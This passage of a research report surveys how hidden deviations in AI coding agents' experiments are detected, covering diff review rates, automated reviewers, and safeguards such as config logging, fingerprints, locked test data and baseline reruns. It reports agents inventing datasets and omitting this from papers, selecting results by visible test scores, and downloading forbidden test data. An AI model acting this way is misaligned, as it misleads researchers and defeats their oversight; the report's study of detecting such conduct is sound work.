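Bodkin and colleagues studied AI research code, which is closer to the experiments at issue here. They analysed public repositories from 224 organisations, with 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026. They counted a pull request as reviewed if someone other than its author had formally reviewed it within eight weeks.

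People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, roughly the same share as in early 2024. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI use, but this gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues weighted the results by contributor.

A made-up example shows how that can happen. Suppose Ana submits 90 pull requests written with AI and 10 without, and colleagues review 60% of each kind. Ben submits 10 with AI and 90 without, and colleagues review 90% of each kind. In total, colleagues reviewed 63 of the 100 pull requests written with AI and 87 of the 100 written without, even though each person's pull requests were reviewed at the same rate with or without AI. Averaging Ana's and Ben's rates, with equal weight for each person, gives 75% for both kinds.

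The contributor-weighted result therefore suggests that reviewers don't neglect a change because AI helped write it. The lower overall rate seems to come from prolific contributors who use AI heavily and whose work gets less review. Since many contributors use AI without leaving a trace, some changes counted as human-written must be AI-written, which would obscure any real difference.

Bodkin and colleagues separately analysed the 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. They called them fleet operators because such accounts submit changes through automation. People reviewed fewer than 30% of these changes, compared with about half in early 2024. In repositories that were active throughout the period, the rate was around 40%. An overnight run of 100 agent experiments is more like these accounts than like a colleague who submits a few changes a week.

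Even where people still review changes, they write less about each line. By June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand changed lines had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for pull requests with signs of AI use, and to 46% for the others. Bodkin and colleagues read this as a sign of declining attention. It could also mean that reviewers are writing as much as before about far more code. The median regular contributor submitted 2.83 times as much code as in early 2024, and the same number of comments spread over that many more lines would give 35% of the old rate. Either explanation should worry an auditor, because each line gets less attention.

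Some researchers at AI companies say they have largely stopped reading code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." The repository figures don't measure how common this is, because they cover only changes submitted to shared public projects. A researcher who has an agent try out an idea on a private copy of the code may never open a pull request, in which case no one else has a reason to read the diff.

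## What automated reviewers find with a diff, a repository or a full record

An AI model can review diffs that would otherwise go unread. It is also easier to study than a human reviewer, because researchers can control what it sees and repeat the same review with more or less information. In recent experiments, automated reviewers received anything from the changed lines to the complete record of a research project. Most of these experiments concern software defects, and none covers the whole range of inputs, so answering the question requires combining results from several of them.

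### Slices of the surrounding program

Program slicing is a way to choose which unchanged code to show a reviewer. A slicing tool starts from the changed statements, adds the statements that supply their values or use their results, and leaves out the rest.

Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review*, compared four versions. Suppose these five lines are the body of a function, and an agent changed only line 4:

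```
1  decay = cfg.decay
2  weight = decay * len(batch)
3  start = time()
4  loss = mse(model, batch) + weight * l1_norm(model)
5  update(model, loss)
```

- **Changed lines with dependencies:** the model sees line 4 and line 2, which sets the `weight` that line 4 uses.
- **Enclosing function:** it sees all five lines, including the irrelevant line 3.
- **Left flow:** the tool takes the variable on the left of the changed assignment, `loss`, and traces backwards through everything that determined its value. This gives lines 1, 2 and 4.
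- **Full flow:** the tool also follows the values on the right-hand side forwards and adds the signatures (names and inputs) of the functions that line 4 calls. This gives lines 1, 2, 4 and 5, plus the signatures of `mse` and `l1_norm`.

The pseudocode for the first version includes dependencies, although Lu and colleagues elsewhere describe it as the plain diff.

They tested all four on 45 changes to C++ code that had caused financial losses at a large short-video company. The average change added 417 lines and touched about 15 functions. The reviewer was Llama 3.1, an open model with 405 billion parameters. A review succeeded if it identified the fault that caused the loss. The last two columns of the table break down the results after filtering.

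| Code given to the model | Faults found before filtering | Faults found after filtering | Logic faults, of 12 | Security faults, of 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed lines with dependencies | 23.7% | 11.1% | 0 | 5 |
| Enclosing function | 31.9% | 11.1% | 4 | 1 |
| Left flow | 37.0% | 20.0% | 1 | 8 |
| Full flow | 39.3% | 20.0% | 1 | 8 |

Before filtering, the model found about two-thirds more faults with full flow than with the changed lines. But 94–97% of its comments on an average change were unrelated to the known fault. The study counts all of these as false alarms, though some may have pointed to other real problems. To filter the comments, Lu and colleagues had the model review each change three times, kept comments that appeared in more than one review, and had the model check those again. The share of unrelated comments fell to 75–78% with left and full flow but stayed around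 90% with the other two versions. Filtering also removed about half of the detections.

Giving the model more code didn't always help. After filtering, full flow did no better than left flow, perhaps because the longer input distracted the model. The enclosing function was best for logic faults and worst for security faults, which included errors such as reading past the end of an array. A departure from a research method is usually more like a logic fault, so an auditor might do better with whole functions than with a slice. However, this rests on four of the 12 faults. Nearly every version found some faults that the others missed, which is a reason to combine them. The low detection rates are weak evidence about current models, as Llama 3.1 dates from 2024.

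Even full flow stops at `cfg.decay` in the example. The tool builds its slices by parsing source code, so the slice is the same whatever value a configuration file or launch command gives this setting. A better tool could search the repository for configuration files, but it would still have to determine which file the run loaded and what overrode its values.

Slicing also needs a changed statement to start from, so it can't help a reviewer find an edit that the agent never made. Left flow, as Lu and colleagues describe it, follows variables only within a function. The slice would therefore leave out the training loop that reported the best of 20 checkpoints, because that loop is outside the function it calls to compute the new loss.

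### The developer's intent

A slice shows more of what the code does, but not what the developer wanted it to do. In *From Code Review to Code Critique*, Maddila, Rashik and colleagues at Meta (2026) describe ARCTIC, a system that compares the two. Its "drift" score measures the gap between a developer's intent and a single diff, not a gradual build-up over many diffs.

ARCTIC works out the intent behind a change from the developer's conversation with the agent, the description of the change, and any plans or linked documents, but not from the code. A model that doesn't see the description or the conversation turns the diff into a numbered list of what changed. Another model compares this list with the intent to check whether the change meets each goal fully, partly or not at all, and whether the agent added anything risky or clearly out of scope. ARCTIC then gives the change a score from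 0 to 100, which falls into one of five categories from "perfect alignment" to "major drift".

Maddila and colleagues tested the score on 118 diffs that people had rated with the same rules. They report a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.907. This measure is

κ = 1 − D/D₀,

where D is the average squared distance between the system's category and the human one, and D₀ is the average that chance alone would produce. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. Because the distances are squared, a mistake of one category costs only a sixteenth as much as a mistake of four.

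The high kappa therefore means that ARCTIC rarely confused a good diff with a terrible one. It chose the exact category in 64.4% of cases, but correctly classified only 7 of 20 diffs with moderate drift and 9 of 25 with significant drift. An experiment that mostly follows its instructions but gets one thing wrong would probably fall in this middle part of the scale. The test set also contained similar numbers of diffs from each category, so kappa would probably be lower in everyday work, where extreme cases are presumably rarer.

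The drift score is computed without any code beyond the diff. It can detect a diff that does something other than what the developer said, but not an inherited setting that undoes a correct diff.

Spotlight, a separate part of ARCTIC, reads the modified files in full and picks out the regions that most need human attention. On 208 diffs with known problems, it found 9.7% of the issues that human reviewers had raised, compared with 3.3% for Meta's existing AI reviewer. Maddila and colleagues removed issues that a reviewer couldn't identify from the diff alone, so this test can't show whether reading whole files helps to find hidden deviations.

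Showing developers the drift score may help them correct their diffs. The score fell by 5.76 points more between two versions of a change among 94 developers who saw it than among 99 who didn't. However, the developers chose whether to use the interface that displayed it. Meta also let some developers approve their own changes with ARCTIC's help. Nobody has traced a defect to these changes, but developers later reversed 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of ordinary changes.

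### Access to the whole repository

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave AI reviewers the text of a reported issue and the full repository of Django, a Python web framework, with an agent's patch applied. The reviewers could open any file, so they didn't depend on a tool to select the right code. They could also run commands and write their own tests, but couldn't use the internet.

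The study used 90 patches that had passed the tests in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. After stricter tests and a later check of every label, 55 counted as wrong and 35 as correct. Three Claude models reviewed each patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers.

| Reviewer | Effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
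| Opus 5.5 | Low | 67% | 6% |
| | Medium | 47% | 6% |
| | High | 45% | 6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 65% | 6% |
| | Medium | 60% | 9% |
| | High | 49% | 9% |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 78% | 6% |
| | Medium | 64% | 20% |
| | High | 51% | 11% |

More effort helped every model, but even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong patches. If one patch in six is wrong, as the stricter tests suggest for Django, Opus at high effort would raise the share of correct patches among those accepted from 83.3% to 91.2%. That is a useful improvement and costs about 12 cents a review, but a human check is still needed. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, which develops a product that uses an AI model to review changes before developers share them. The researchers' conclusion that no setting is a strong safeguard does not favor that product.

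The 45% may be too harsh a measure of the reviewers. Shen and colleagues had a model assess whether each issue required the behaviour that the strict test checked. The model's answer was yes for only 6 of the 55 wrong patches, no for 32 and unsure for 14. The other three had not failed any strict test. The reviewers may have been reasonable to accept some of the 32. An auditor of experiments has the same difficulty when the intended method depends on convention.

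Opus also seemed to remember many of the official fixes from its training. Before the main test, it reproduced 67% of the new lines in those fixes from the issue text alone. In reviews where memory of the fix seemed to influence the verdict, Opus accepted 71% of wrong patches, compared with 46% in the others. Differences in patch difficulty could explain this gap, but it at least suggests that remembering the fixes didn't keep the error rate down to 45%.

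Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, found even weaker judgement. Their benchmark gives agents 20 programming requests in a row, each building on the code the agent left behind. For the review experiment, they paired each of 1,090 wrong implementations with a correct one of the same request by the same model. Ten models then judged all 2,180 without knowing who had written them.

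The reviewers were right 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Seven of the models accepted 77–95% of the wrong implementations, while the other three, all from OpenAI, rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. So the models differed mainly in how readily they accepted code, not in how well they could tell good code from bad. Cuadron and Gupta limit this conclusion to reviewers given the information their study provided. On a comparable measure that weights both kinds of error equally, Opus 5.5 at high effort scored 74% on the Django patches, so the result depends heavily on the task and the set-up.

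Agents in the same study repaired more newly failing tests when they were told that verification had failed. Without any message, they repaired 8–30% of these tests during the next request, depending on the model. After a single message, they repaired 28–60%. A researcher can sometimes send such a message without reading any code, for example when an agent's rerun of the baseline doesn't match the published score.

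### Code and logs of an entire project

The studies discussed so far examine whether a change to a program is correct. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested whether an auditor could find flaws in the method of a research project. They used projects by Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out machine learning research from the initial plan to the finished paper.

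They looked for four problems: choosing favourable benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing metrics, and running many experiments but reporting only those with the best test results (post-hoc selection). For each problem they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. They gave the auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rules describing what to look for, and it judged each project once from the paper alone and once from the paper with the logs and all the code.

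| Problem | Accuracy, paper alone | Detected / false alarms | Accuracy, with logs and code | Detected / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark selection | 57.5% | 67% / 52% | 72.5% | 87% / 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 47% / 56% | 80.0% | 83% / 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 42% / 44% | 73.5% | 76% / 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 32% / 25% | 70.0% | 67% / 27% |

"Detected" is the share of flawed projects that the auditor flagged (the true-positive rate), and "false alarms" is the share of sound projects that it flagged (the false-positive rate). When the auditor had only the paper, its accuracy was close to chance. Adding the logs and code improved it on all four problems, most of all on data leakage.

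Even the improved rates would produce many false alarms, because flaws are unlikely to affect half of real projects. Suppose 10 of 100 projects have data leakage. The auditor would flag about 8 of those 10, but also about 20 of the 90 sound projects, so roughly seven in ten of its warnings would be wrong. The auditor could still be worth using if each warning takes a few minutes to check.

The comparison used whole programs and logs, not diffs, and no condition provided the code without the logs, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the code and how much from the logs, or what an auditor would have found in the changed lines. Luo and colleagues also added the data leakage and metric misuse by hand, because these flaws were rare or absent in the systems' own work. For leakage, they changed the code so that the training data included the test data, and edited the logs to match.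 An agent's accidental leak might leave less consistent evidence.

In other parts of the study, the systems deviated on their own. Luo and colleagues gave them a dataset in which 20% or 30% of the test labels were deliberately wrong, so an honest method should score at most about 80% or 70%. In four of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100%. It had replaced the supplied dataset with a smaller or invented one and had not looked at the test labels. The final papers sometimes omitted the replacement. Agent Laboratory also invented a dataset once, and its logs gave faster training or prototyping as the reason.

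Post-hoc selection can happen entirely outside an experiment's code. Both systems choose which of their experiments to develop or report with the test scores visible. Luo and colleagues took sets of five completed experiments and reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results appeared to have the best test result. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that experiment under the original scores, but chose it 49% of the time after the reversal. The diff for the chosen experiment would be the same however the system had picked it.

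### Checking a report against the record

In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested whether a fuller record helps people as well as models. Their system of the same name, built for computational research, saves each request it makes to its tools with the result and the state of the code. A scientist can question an "audit agent", a model that searches this record and points to the evidence for its answers.

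In the main human test, eight machine learning researchers each had up to one hour to find errors in an AI-written paper about one of DiscoveryAgent's projects. Four received the paper and the codebase, and the other four also received the project's record and an audit agent.

The group with only the code found 0.25 planted errors per person, and the group with audit agents found 3.50. Of the 33 problems the audit-agent group reported, 14 matched a planted error, compared with 1 of the 21 the code-only group reported. The other reports weren't necessarily mistaken, because the paper may have contained errors that nobody planted.

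This large gap comes from only four people in each group, and Queen and colleagues were testing their own system. The second group also had both a fuller record and a model to search it. Someone with the same codebase and an ordinary coding agent might have done nearly as well. The human reviewers who found 44% of planted defects in a short diff had a much easier job than the code-only group, who had to check a whole paper against a large body of unfamiliar code.

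Queen and colleagues put the errors in the paper rather than the code, changing an account of the project so that it misrepresented what the code or logs showed. To find such an error, a reader has to compare a written claim with the record of what happened. An auditor of an agent's experiment makes a similar comparison if the instruction is explicit, for example when the researcher asked for 200 epochs and the log shows 50. But if the agent broke an unwritten convention, the auditor has no written instruction to compare with the record.

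This difference probably explains why automated auditors did so well in another part of the study. Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from a DiscoveryAgent report, falsified 25 of them, and asked a model to find the false ones. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of false claims it found with the share of claims it flagged that were false. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 0.965 out of 1 with the full record and 0.268 with only the report. The auditor with the full record only had to find the true value in it, whereas the reviewers in BOBA, who barely beat chance, had to decide for themselves whether code was correct.

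Evidence was harder to find when the record was poorly organised. The same auditor scored lower on the records of two other research agents. One report stated that one type of measurement was available for 58.7% of the data, when the true figure was 44.3%. The auditor caught this error in only three of six audits, because the dataset summary referred to another file for the number. In another report, Queen and colleagues had deleted a warning that the agent had used the same validation data both to choose its model and to evaluate it. The auditor missed this in all three audits, although the evidence was in the record, scattered across separate experiments.

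Audit agents also helped uncover errors that nobody had planted. In a project on predicting the effects of protein mutations, DiscoveryAgent used a set of saved predictions. An audit agent traced them to a download of the held-out test data, which the system had been told to avoid, and identified the round of research in which it happened. The team went back to the last clean checkpoint and repeated the later rounds.

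In a genetics project, an audit found that DiscoveryAgent had misidentified paralogs, which are genes that arose as copies of a common ancestor. It had grouped genes by the first letters of their names, so all genes whose names began with "CD" counted as paralogs. This error undermined the conclusion of that round of research. The rule was in the code, where a reviewer who knew some genetics could have seen that it made no biological sense.

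## Records and restrictions that expose what a diff omits

An auditor can search only records saved while the experiment was running. A researcher using an ordinary coding agent therefore has to decide in advance what the program should record and which files the agent may not change.

### Comparing the settings of two runs

If a program saves its effective configuration at the start of every run, an auditor can compare the settings of the baseline run and the new run line by line. Hydra, a Python library that manages settings, does part of this automatically, according to its documentation page *working directory*. It gives each run a folder with the configuration in one file and the options from the launch command in another.

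Such files would expose an agent that ran its code on a tenth of the data and reported that score, because the saved options would include the one it used. A saved effective configuration would also expose the file that overrode the new number of training epochs, because the comparison would show 50 on both sides instead of the 50 and 200 the researcher expected.

Hydra saves only the settings that pass through it, so its record omits defaults set inside ordinary functions. The ocean model MOM6 keeps a fuller record. According to MOM6's *Runtime parameter system*, the routine that reads the model's parameters also logs each one to a file. After an update, users can run the same configuration with the old and new versions and compare the two files to see which defaults changed.

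A saved setting may still have had no effect on part of a run. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026), a study of simulated robots, reports that one function rebuilt the training environments from a partial configuration that lacked the random seed. The recorded seed controlled the network's starting values and the learning algorithm's sampling, but not the noise or the placement of objects. A comparison of settings would have missed this because the recorded seed was correct.

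In the example where the training loop reports the best of 20 checkpoints, the rule is written in the loop's code and doesn't appear in the configuration. Even if it were a setting, it would have the same value in both runs, so the comparison would not show it. To find it, an auditor would have to read the full list of settings, which the comparison was meant to make unnecessary.

### Fingerprints of data, models and software

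A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and in practice, changing even one byte gives a different one. A program can save the hash of every dataset and model it loads. For a data split, it can sort the identifiers of the examples in each part and hash the list.

A changed fingerprint (hash) exposes a replaced model or an altered dataset, but a matching fingerprint can also reveal a problem. If the researcher asked for duplicates to be removed and the prepared data has the same fingerprint as last week, the program must have loaded the old cached copy. If a variable called `val_data` has the same fingerprint as the test set, its name is misleading. Fingerprints of whole files can't reveal a partial overlap, because two lists that share 99% of their examples have completely different fingerprints. To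 find the overlap, the auditor needs the lists themselves.

The checkpoint example passes a simple fingerprint check, because the data files are the right ones. If the program also recorded what it used each file for, the fault would show up as the same fingerprint beside both "choose checkpoint" and "final score".

The timing of the fingerprint matters. In *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* (2026), a comparison of language models went wrong because Ollama, the software that ran them, converted two models to new files partway through. Ollama used the old files for the first requests and the new files for the rest. The team had taken fingerprints only at the start, so its first report listed the old files. The team now takes fingerprints again after each part of the comparison.

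The same team could not reproduce its published score of 57%. It had not kept the individual outputs, and it had recorded the code version at the end of the run, after the code had changed. Recording the version too late is an easy mistake to make when an agent keeps editing code during an experiment.

Hashes and version numbers also help reveal changes in the software environment. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of a project on training language models by reinforcement learning, describes a result that would not reproduce because a dependency had been updated, although the problem looked like bad luck with the random seed. The project's run records include library versions and a hash of the evaluation script so that people can trace such changes.

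Comparing full lists of installed packages produces many irrelevant differences. *Modelstamp* (2026) presents a tool that looks only for changes that matter to a saved model. In one of 14 test scenarios, the tool singled out a small update to scikit-learn among changes to six unrelated packages.

*AcroMELD* (2026), which describes a system for recovering forms from PDF files, combines several of these records. Each checkpoint stores the effective configuration, a fingerprint of the code, and the state of early stopping. The early-stopping state could reveal a stopping rule that an agent forgot to remove. But *AcroMELD* warns that such records do not make an experiment correct. Similarly, *XScientist* (2026), which describes a record-keeping system for AI research, notes that a matching hash shows only that the content agrees with the record.

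### Locking the evaluation script and the test data

A researcher can also prevent some deviations by protecting files from the agent's edits. *FML-bench* (2025), a benchmark of machine learning research, protected its evaluation files differently for each of three agents. The designers told The AI Scientist not to edit the files and restored the originals before every evaluation in case it did. AIDE could edit only one file, so they kept the evaluation code in another. Claude Code had permission to read and run the evaluation files, and the designers blocked it from changing its permissions.

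These measures protect the script but do not stop an agent from reading the test labels. *MELD* (2026) describes a system of cooperating research agents that keeps the labels and scoring programs outside the agents' workspace for this reason.

*Scientist World* (2026) also fixes the order of events. An agent develops its method with a visible evaluator that uses training data. The system then makes the method read-only before bringing in the hidden test from a clean copy. If the test job crashes, the agent gets five turns to fix problems such as missing packages without changing the method.

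In the checkpoint example, a lock can do harm or good. If the researcher locks the existing training loop, the agent can't stop it from reporting the best of 20 test scores. If the test data arrives only after training, as in *Scientist World*, the checkpoint has to be chosen some other way, and the reported score is no longer inflated.

An agent that can't see the test data may still have access to other information. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a run in which one agent read another's unfinished solution through a shared version-control database, and recommends a fresh copy of the repository for each run. In an earlier part of the same project, agents had improved a score computed on data they could see, so the improvement could have come from a better algorithm or from a closer fit to that data.

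The main drawback of locking is the work of separating evaluation from training in code that mixes them. Locking also doesn't suit experiments meant to change the evaluation, such as some *RExBench* tasks.

### Rerunning the unmodified baseline

Researchers often compare a new result with a number from an earlier paper that used different hardware and library versions. Rerunning the old code with the same command removes these differences. *MELD* reran the old code because the same random seeds produced different networks under different versions of two libraries.

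*AblateCell* (2026) presents an agent that tests the components of biology models. The agent reproduces the original result before it removes any components. It uses each repository's default settings without tuning them, so a faulty default would affect the original model and every altered version.

In the checkpoint example, rerunning the baseline fixes the comparison because the same loop then produces both scores. But the researcher may not notice that anything was wrong. If the checkpoints' scores have a correlation of 0.8, the loop inflates accuracy by about 0.9 points, so the baseline would score roughly 85.9% instead of 85%. That increase is less than one standard error, so the researcher could easily attribute it to chance.

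Reruns also vary when nothing is wrong. *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (2026) compared two sets of records for the same 200 training runs. Forty matched exactly and 160 differed. The study attributes the differences to ordinary variation in GPU calculations between executions.

*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) gives a sense of how large such variation can be. In a contest for coding agents, the standard deviation of a single score was about 1.5 tasks out of 58, or 2.6 percentage points. The difference between two independent scores then has a standard deviation of

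√2 × 2.6 ≈ 3.7 points.

This noise would usually hide a deviation that lowers the result by two points. With k runs of each version, the noise falls to 3.7/√k points, so a researcher would need about 14 runs of each to reduce it to one point. Rerunning an experiment once doubles the computing it requires, and a precise comparison can require far more.

### Switching the new feature off

An auditor can turn off the penalty in the example from the start of the report by setting `cfg.l1_weight` to zero. The new code should then give the same result as the old code. If it doesn't, the agent has changed something besides the penalty, such as the order of the data. This test is a good way to find unrequested edits whose effects a reader of the diff missed.

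In *RegHarness*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) required such a test for changes to the code of a robot-control system. Claude Opus 5.5 studied failed runs and put each proposed improvement behind a switch that was off by default. With the switch off, the new version had to be byte-for-byte equivalent to the previous one. The researchers then chose which switches to turn on, selecting 41 of 55 in one round.

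An exact match is possible only if the program behaves the same way every time. Otherwise, the auditor can compare the program's intermediate values, which are more sensitive than a final score. *TTrace* (2025) notes that a program with a silent bug can produce almost the same loss curve as a correct one for many steps. Its tool, which checks training spread across several processors, gives both programs the same starting parameters and data and compares their intermediate values.

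The auditor should also check that switching the feature on changes something. This check would have exposed the faulty *RExBench* code that always used 0.0.

A switch-off test doesn't check whether the feature is correct when it is on, and it can't find faults in the old code. With the new loss term off, the loop in the checkpoint example returns the best of 20 scores for the old loss, exactly as before, so the test passes. The test requires at least one more run, and some changes, such as a reorganised data pipeline, are hard to put behind a switch. The switches also add code that someone has to review.

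### Faults that both runs share

A faulty default that the agent leaves unchanged can pass all these checks. Suppose again that the researcher wants ordinary cross-entropy and the old loss function smooths the labels. The two configurations match, and so do the data fingerprints. The locked script correctly scores a model trained with the wrong loss. The baseline rerun also smooths the labels, and the switch-off test returns the old result.

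Finding such a fault requires a comparison with something outside the codebase. *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training* (2026) examines whether a separate implementation of the same specification learns in the same way, which rerunning the same code can't establish. Writing a second implementation takes a lot of work, and if the two learn differently, someone still has to find out which is wrong.

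For a single function, a calculation by hand may be enough. Suppose a model that distinguishes 40 kinds of object gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and spreads the other 0.1 evenly over the 39 wrong answers. The ordinary cross-entropy is −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11. If the loss function instead shifts a tenth of the target to the wrong answers, the result is

0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 5.97 ≈ 0.69.

One test input would expose the smoothing in seconds. The difficulty is knowing that this function is worth testing.

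### Summaries of what the agent read and checked

The trajectory can help reviewers decide where to look, but it is often too long to read during a review. In November 2026, Estes and colleagues proposed extracting a short summary from it for reviewers to read beside the diff. They started with the information reviewers are known to need and identified which parts a trajectory could supply.

To help reveal hidden deviations, the summary would list files that the agent read but did not change, and search results that it never opened. For each function or variable the agent edited, the summary would show whether the agent searched for the code that uses it, how many of the results the agent opened, and whether any test ran that code. It would also list the tests run after the last edit and show whether each came from the project or the agent, and whether the agent changed a test between runs.

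In the checkpoint example, the training loop calls the loss function that the agent edited. The summary would probably list the loop's file, either as one the agent read but didn't change or as a search result it never opened. That would give a reviewer a lead that the diff lacks. If the agent never searched for code that uses the function, the summary would show that instead.

Fixed rules would extract most of the summary's content, and a checker would confirm that each cited step exists and contains the quoted text. The checker wouldn't confirm that the agent's statements are true, so the summary would label the agent's reasoning as the agent's own explanation. Someone would also have to remove passwords and other private information before publishing the summary.

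This is still a proposal, which Estes and colleagues illustrate with a single agent run. They plan to test it by giving reviewers the diff alone, the full trajectory or the extracted evidence, and mainly measuring how often reviewers approve incorrect changes. A study of AI reviewers by Guo and colleagues, which Estes and colleagues cite, gives some reason to expect the extracted evidence to work better than the full trajectory. In that study, the full trajectory did not give the best balance between catching wrong patches and rejecting correct ones.

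### Parameter Golf

OpenAI's Parameter Golf, a public contest in 2026, combined several of these measures on a large scale. Entrants competed to train the best language model that fits into 16 megabytes, including code, within ten minutes on eight GPUs. They started from a shared codebase with a fixed dataset and supplied evaluation scripts. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports that more than 1,000 people sent in over 2,000 submissions, and that the vast majority mentioned using coding agents.

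Many submissions were small changes to entries that already led the ranking, which spread good ideas quickly but also spread bad ones. When an entry outside the rules scored unusually well, other agents sometimes copied the idea and built on it. *Return to the Competition*, by the participant anthonymaio, describes one such episode. On 27 March, the organisers ruled out a technique that stores counts of word sequences, and this invalidated anthonymaio's own best score.

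An auditor who reads only the diff can miss a fault that was already in the baseline. If an agent adopts a leading entry that relies on an invalid idea and changes one setting, the diff is a single harmless line.

CodeSOTA, a site that tracks AI results, explains that each submission had to add a new folder. GitHub would therefore show a copied script in the pull request as entirely new, even if the entrant had changed only ten lines. To see those ten lines, a reviewer had to work out which earlier entry the script came from and compare the two.

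At times hundreds of submissions arrived in a day, too many for the organisers to inspect by hand. OpenAI built a triage tool, based on its coding agent Codex, that flagged submissions for human review. The organisers also reproduced every entry on the main leaderboard themselves.

In *Parameter Golf*, an outside analysis, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) found scores for 1,478 submissions, of which OpenAI had verified only 61. Entrants had reported most of the other scores themselves, and those scores had been partially rerun at best. Paudel and Sheshappanavar excluded 48 scores because the results were good enough to make them suspect that the validation data had leaked into the model.

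The evaluation was less fixed than it sounds. The contest measured bits per byte:

bits per byte = bits the model needs to encode the text / bytes in the text.

The score is the number of bits a model needs per byte of text, so lower is better. According to a guide on the documentation site Mintlify, the scoring function was in the training script, which was the file entrants edited. The guide also says that submissions with a new tokenizer (the component that divides text into units) received closer checks, because a mistake in counting bytes makes the score look too good. For example, a model that needs 1.1 million bits for a text of 1 million bytes should score 1.10. If a faulty table counts the text as 1.1 million bytes, the model scores 1.00, which would have beaten every verified entry.

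Changing how entrants scored a model could also improve the score more than changing the model. Paudel and Sheshappanavar report that giving the model more preceding text during evaluation improved the score by 0.032. The whole last phase of the contest improved the verified record by about 0.006. Entrants corrected an error in the evaluation loop only in that phase, after weeks of small improvements.

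The contest shows that small changes don't make auditing easy when there are thousands of them and each inherits its predecessor's faults. Rerunning entries filters out scores that can't be reproduced, but an entry with leaked data would get the same excellent score again, so the organisers also had to judge whether the method was valid.

The competition doesn't show how well people audit by diff, because nobody counted how many invalid entries reviewers recognised from the changed lines or compared that with reading whole scripts. OpenAI doesn't report how often its triage tool was wrong. The organisers were also enforcing rules whose limits some entrants deliberately tested, rather than checking whether an agent had followed a researcher's instructions.

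### Linking each claim to the code and run behind it

These records are of little use if the final report doesn't match them. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, examined 135 submissions from nine agents. In 90 of them the paper didn't match the code, and in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence.

In *Review the Code, Not the Story*, Chen (2026) proposes peer review that starts from the code. Researchers would submit their code, data and settings with a short list of claims. For each claim, they would name the script that produces the evidence, the measure, the baselines and the expected direction of the result. An AI system run by the journal or conference would then rebuild the software environment, run the scripts and report to human reviewers how well the evidence supports each claim.

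Chen's invented example is a method for scheduling network traffic. The claim that it reduces delays holds in five runs, but only on artificial traffic, so the system marks it as limited to that setting. The claim that it preserves throughput is partly supported because one baseline failed at the highest loss rate. The third claim, that the method works in real 5G networks, has no corresponding script, so the system marks it as unsupported.

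In the checkpoint example, this procedure would require a script for the baseline as well as for the new loss, which would lead to a fair comparison. It is less certain to expose the selection rule, because the script would reproduce the inflated score. The system would have to recognise the fault when it searched the code for tuning on test data, and automated reviewers make many mistakes at that kind of task.

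Chen describes a protocol that nobody has yet deployed. Some experiments are too expensive to rerun in full, so Chen suggests smaller checks for those. Researchers could also appeal, since the system might flag errors they did not make.

A research team can adopt part of the idea without waiting for a journal. In *Stream Assembly Is an Uncontrolled Treatment in Streaming Intrusion-Detection Benchmarks* (2026), a study of tools that detect network attacks, software generates every measured number in the text from saved run records. If a number has no record, the software does not produce the paper. According to the paper, this proves only where a number came from, not that the code, the labels or the interpretation are correct.

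### Which remedies expose which deviations

The ratings below follow from how each remedy works, since no study has compared them directly. "Yes" means the remedy exposes a typical case if someone checks its output, and "partly" means it gives only a clue or works only in some set-ups. The locked evaluation includes hidden test data. Code-first review has no column because it combines several of the other remedies.

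| Hidden deviation | Compared settings | Fingerprints | Locked evaluation | Baseline rerun | Switch-off test | Trajectory summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty default in both runs | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Configuration file that overrides an edit | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Test data used to choose a model | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Unchanged script that measures the wrong thing | No | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |
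| Option in the launch command | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Changed library or model file | No | Yes | No | Partly | No | No |
| Outdated cached data | No | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Edit that the agent missed | Partly | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Information the agent should not have read | No | No | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Drift over many diffs | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
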